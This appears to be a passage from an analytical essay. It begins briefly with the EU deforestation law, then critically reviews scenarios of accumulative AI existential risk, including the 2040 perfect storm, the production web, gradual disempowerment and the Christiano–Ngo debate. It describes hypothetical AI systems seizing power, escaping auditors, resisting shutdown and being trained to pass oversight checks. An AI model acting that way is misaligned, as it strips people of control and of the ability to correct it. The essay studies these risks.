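The law's main duties don't yet apply, so nobody can have measured its full effect on forests. There is some evidence that countries are preparing for it. The European Commission cites a count by the non-profit Forest Trends of more than 60 government initiatives in at least 25 producer countries as of February 2026. Many deal with land ownership and record-keeping, which could be useful for other purposes too. But Brazil had excellent satellite data under Bolsonaro and forest loss still rose, so a new database is only weak evidence that a country will clear less forest.

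The Commission projects that the law will prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation and 49 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. It also cites research that the seven commodities caused more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020. The projected reduction is therefore about 5% of that deforestation, which seems plausible for a law that affects only what one group of countries buys and sells. The reduction could be smaller because of leakage, or larger if other big importers copied the rules.

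The Commission's projection implies that two years of delay would have led to the loss of about 416,000 hectares (4,160 km²) of forest, more than Brazil cleared in the Amazon in the year to July 2026. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the cutoff date stayed at the end of 2020. Anyone who cleared forest during the delay risked being unable to sell goods from that land to Europe later, which may have deterred some landowners.

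## Scenarios in which many small harms end in collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that many modest disruptions from AI could together end civilisation, even if no AI system has that goal. This is Kahn's argument about small decisions, applied to the whole world. The support for it comes from scenarios and analogies, because no such collapse has happened.

### The accumulative hypothesis

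An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the usual story, a superintelligent machine causes one abruptly. In the standard example, a system told to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may alter the climate irreversibly.

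She describes four stages:

1. Different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as a flood of false news or a wave of job losses.
2. The disruptions spread through connected systems. Each kind of AI affects only some parts of society, so the damage follows particular routes.
3. Disruptions from different sources meet and make each other worse.
4. Society loses its capacity to correct itself, and each new disruption adds to the instability.

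The flash crash went through the first three stages on a small scale, but the exchanges could still halt trading and cancel the worst trades.

The paper contains no calculations, but a simple invented one shows how the stages could fit together. Suppose that when one essential service fails, it causes r further failures on average, and each of those causes r more. If r is below 1, the expected total is

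1 + r + r² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose r starts at 0.5 and five separate problems each raise it by 0.1:

| Problems so far | r | Expected failures from one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.0 | no limit |

The first problem adds half a failure to the expected total, which hardly anyone would notice. The fifth is no bigger, but after it, only the size of the network limits the expected damage from a single fault. If people bring r back to 0.5 after each problem, the expected total never exceeds 2.5. The hypothesis therefore holds only if correction fails several times in a row and the problems add up instead of cancelling out.

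### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one scenario, set in 2040, AI assistants make decisions for people and keep them company, and household devices such as fridges and mirrors are online. Criminals hack these devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world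 economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Order is much harder to restore because people have stopped trusting the news and their governments. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

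Some systems in this story, such as the trading programs, are narrow optimisers. But the story also includes AI agents that adapt their persuasion to each person, networks of hacked devices that can act partly on their own, and software that helps design pathogens. Many of the harms come from people deliberately misusing these systems, which is a different problem from an optimisation target that leaves something out.

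The collapse begins with a coordinated attack on three continents, which a program that only ranks posts or sells shares could not organise. Without the attack, the world of 2040 would be unequal, suspicious and unpleasant, but it would still function. The scenario therefore shows at most that narrow systems might weaken a society that something else then breaks. The general hypothesis allows for other triggers, such as a severe solar storm, but someone would still have to show that society would have survived the storm if narrow systems had not weakened it first.

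### Two objections, and a related model

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains well why a crisis would spread, but not why people could never recover from it. World economic output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, and the connections that spread the virus also helped to distribute vaccines.

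She also considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity is an advantage because it encourages regulators to watch for harms that build up across several sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She recommends computer simulations to refine the hypothesis but hasn't run them, and she acknowledges that nobody yet knows which warning signs to look for. Her diagram also allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not count against the hypothesis. Until somebody specifies what to measure, it will be hard to find evidence that could disprove it.

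Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how the harms might interact. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that some harms could reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Responding to repeated attacks could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
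- Rich people could buy protection from the damage, which would give them less reason to stop it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

Each of these would raise r in the calculation above, but some interactions could lower it. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms too.

He acknowledges that both the 2040 scenario and his own routes to catastrophe are speculative. He wants to show only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, so he concentrates on cases where the harms outweigh benefits such as better cyber defence. This is a sensible way to look for possible failures, but it can't show how likely they are.

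He also assumes that AI will equal or exceed human performance at many tasks. The interacting harms he describes could then lead to catastrophe in three ways: a few people or countries gain extreme power, people gradually hand over most decisions to AI, or AI systems seize power for themselves. The gradual handover is closest to the claim about narrow optimisers, because he thinks the AI systems making those decisions might work best with easily measured targets such as GDP, which are poor measures of human well-being.

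### Easily measured goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a handover of this sort in 2019. It is much easier to train an AI system to achieve something measurable than to achieve what people really want. For example, a police force could train one to reduce reported crime, and the system might succeed by suppressing complaints. Christiano expected organisations with easily measured goals to outcompete the rest and control a growing share of the world's resources. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over the future, in what he called a slow-rolling catastrophe.

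The speed of such a collapse would depend on the size of the competitive advantage. In an invented example, organisations with measurable goals start with 10% of all resources and grow by 5% a year, while the others grow by 3%. They would control half of all resources after about 114 years, which leaves plenty of time for a correction. If they grew by 13% a year instead, it would take about 24 years.

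Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised the argument in 2021. He took it to be about narrow systems that are not agents, meaning they don't plan and act in pursuit of their own goals, and he doubted that such systems could do what it describes. To hide the failures of a police force, a system would have to anticipate investigations, surveys and determined human opponents over months or years. That takes general reasoning, and Ngo thought a system capable of it would be easier to train towards vague goals, so there would be less need for crude measurable ones.

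He also thought the competitive pressure was weaker than the story suggests. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so they can afford to pass up some profit. Governments already regulate finance and health care heavily to prevent much smaller harms. Voters rarely examine laws closely enough to force politicians to optimise for anything. He added that millions of optimisers with different goals might mostly cancel each other out, and that narrow AI also helps people steer the future. Search engines, for example, make information easier to find.

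Christiano replied that he had not meant to claim anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in his story understand the world in detail and know what they are doing. People are the ones who work by trial and error, because they choose systems by their measurable results without understanding how those systems work. He thought researchers would most likely find ways to train AI towards hard-to-measure goals, and said his story described what would happen if they failed.

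Ngo asked Christiano about Facebook's news feed, which Ngo thought weakly steered the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought it steered the future about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Polarisation is a side effect of optimising the feed for clicks, and he didn't expect this effect to grow into control over the long-term future as the technology improved. He was more concerned about testing many versions of a product and keeping whichever does best, because on a large enough scale this would push the world towards whatever the test measured.

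After the exchange, Ngo no longer fully endorsed his criticism, because it addressed a claim Christiano hadn't made. Neither defended the idea that narrow, non-agentic systems could take control of the future from humans. But that would require much more than causing large-scale, irreversible harm. A news feed, for example, might contribute to killings in Myanmar without having any lasting control over history.

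They still disagreed about correction. Training requires an enormous number of judgements about whether a system did well, so each must take little time and effort. When people decide whether to keep using a finished system, they can check it much more thoroughly, including by looking at its effects after a year. Ngo expected these checks to catch systems that had merely learned to score well in training. Christiano expected developers to start training systems to pass the later checks too, perhaps using ten thousand records of past one-year plans. Passing them would then be weaker evidence that a system was doing what people wanted.

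### When no one is responsible

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the risks that AI poses to whole societies by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant to cause it. One of its six categories is diffusion of responsibility, in which no single institution is mainly responsible for creating or using the technology that does the damage. The paper illustrates this category with one real example, the flash crash, and two fictional stories.

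In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free program that predicts things about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to predict whether applicants are likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same program to prioritise investigations, so they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests reaches social media and becomes new data, which further raises those people's predicted risk of arrest. Courts and regulators try to ban the program but struggle because the information is publicly available.

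A narrow system would be enough for this scenario, because the program only has to make predictions that employers and the police act on. The harm is serious and could be widespread, and a person can't get back ten years lost to unemployment. But it falls on only part of the population, and a government could end the loop by forbidding employers to ask the question.

Critch and Russell then claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, but their story, "The Production Web", depends on much more capable AI. Companies buy software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any human job more cheaply than people can, and firms that insist on human workers go out of business. At first, life improves in almost every country. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade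 with one another, until together they can make everything they need.

Economic feedback fails at that point because these companies can operate without human customers or workers, so they no longer have to keep people alive and fairly satisfied. They pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies deplete farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. In the best ending, people manage to shut them down and endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

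The unmentioned attributes in this scenario are like the groundwater in Kansas, but an irrigation controller can't build its own pumps or run the company that sells them. The scenario depends on systems that can replace nearly all human labour, including that of the engineers who would otherwise modify the software or switch it off.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, develops this idea without assuming a self-contained web of companies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't operate without people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people badly enough may face strikes, unpaid taxes or an army that refuses to shoot them. If AI could do this work, institutions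 would have less reason to respond to what people want, and votes or protests might not make up for the lost bargaining power. The loss could also spread from the economy to government, because companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the governments meant to restrain them.

The argument requires AI that can replace people across most of the economy and the state, but not AI that disobeys anyone or plans a takeover. Narrow optimisers would not be enough, though a weaker form of the same mechanism already exists. Facebook earned very little from its users in Myanmar and hired almost no moderators who could read their language.

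Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he doubted this kind of failure would occur if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. He argued that people could then use capable AI to understand what was happening and protect their own interests. Christiano had made a similar objection to an earlier version of the production web. The objection seems persuasive for people who own shares or land, since an AI system could manage their property for them. It is less clear what an AI system could do for people who have no property and whose work nobody needs, unless the state continues to protect them.

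### What each level of disaster would take to prove

These scenarios often move from serious harm to the end of civilisation without separate evidence for the later steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try to prevent this by separating disasters that people could recover from and three permanent outcomes. Their October 2026 preprint is entirely conceptual and estimates no probabilities, but it makes clear how much more evidence the stronger claims need:

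| Outcome | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Severe disruption | How a failure spreads, and why backups and emergency measures don't contain it |
| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Why the survivors could never rebuild enough for a viable future |
| Permanent disempowerment | Why people could never regain real influence over their future |
| Extinction | How every surviving population dies, including remote ones |

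Researchers can already collect evidence for the first row by tracing which hospitals depend on which power stations, measuring how often operators notice a fault in time, and testing whether a shutdown works without cutting off other services. Evidence for irreversible collapse is much harder to find. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years may still recover later, so to show that recovery is impossible, researchers would have to explain what had permanently removed the knowledge, resources or cooperation needed to rebuild.

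Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference with probabilities. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding them all once C has happened, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome is then 0.1% if Q is 99%, and 1% if Q is 90%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still differ tenfold in their estimates of existential risk. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which might never involve a recognisable catastrophe.

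The perfect storm of 2040 is mainly about C. It describes in detail how a blackout could lead to riots and war, but contains very little about Q. The production web does more to explain why people might not recover, because the companies control what people need to live and are hard to shut down. But this explanation depends on assuming far more capable systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki also respond to the objection that only superintelligence could cause such outcomes. They argue that a system with specialised abilities can be dangerous if it is widespread or controls something important, and that many organisations using the same model may make the same mistake at once. But they add that this doesn't show that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential outcome.

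A claim of irreversible harm is far weaker than a claim of irreversible collapse. If farmers drained the aquifer under western Kansas, nobody alive today would see it refill. Many towns there would shrink or disappear, but the people who left could still vote, find other work and buy food grown elsewhere.
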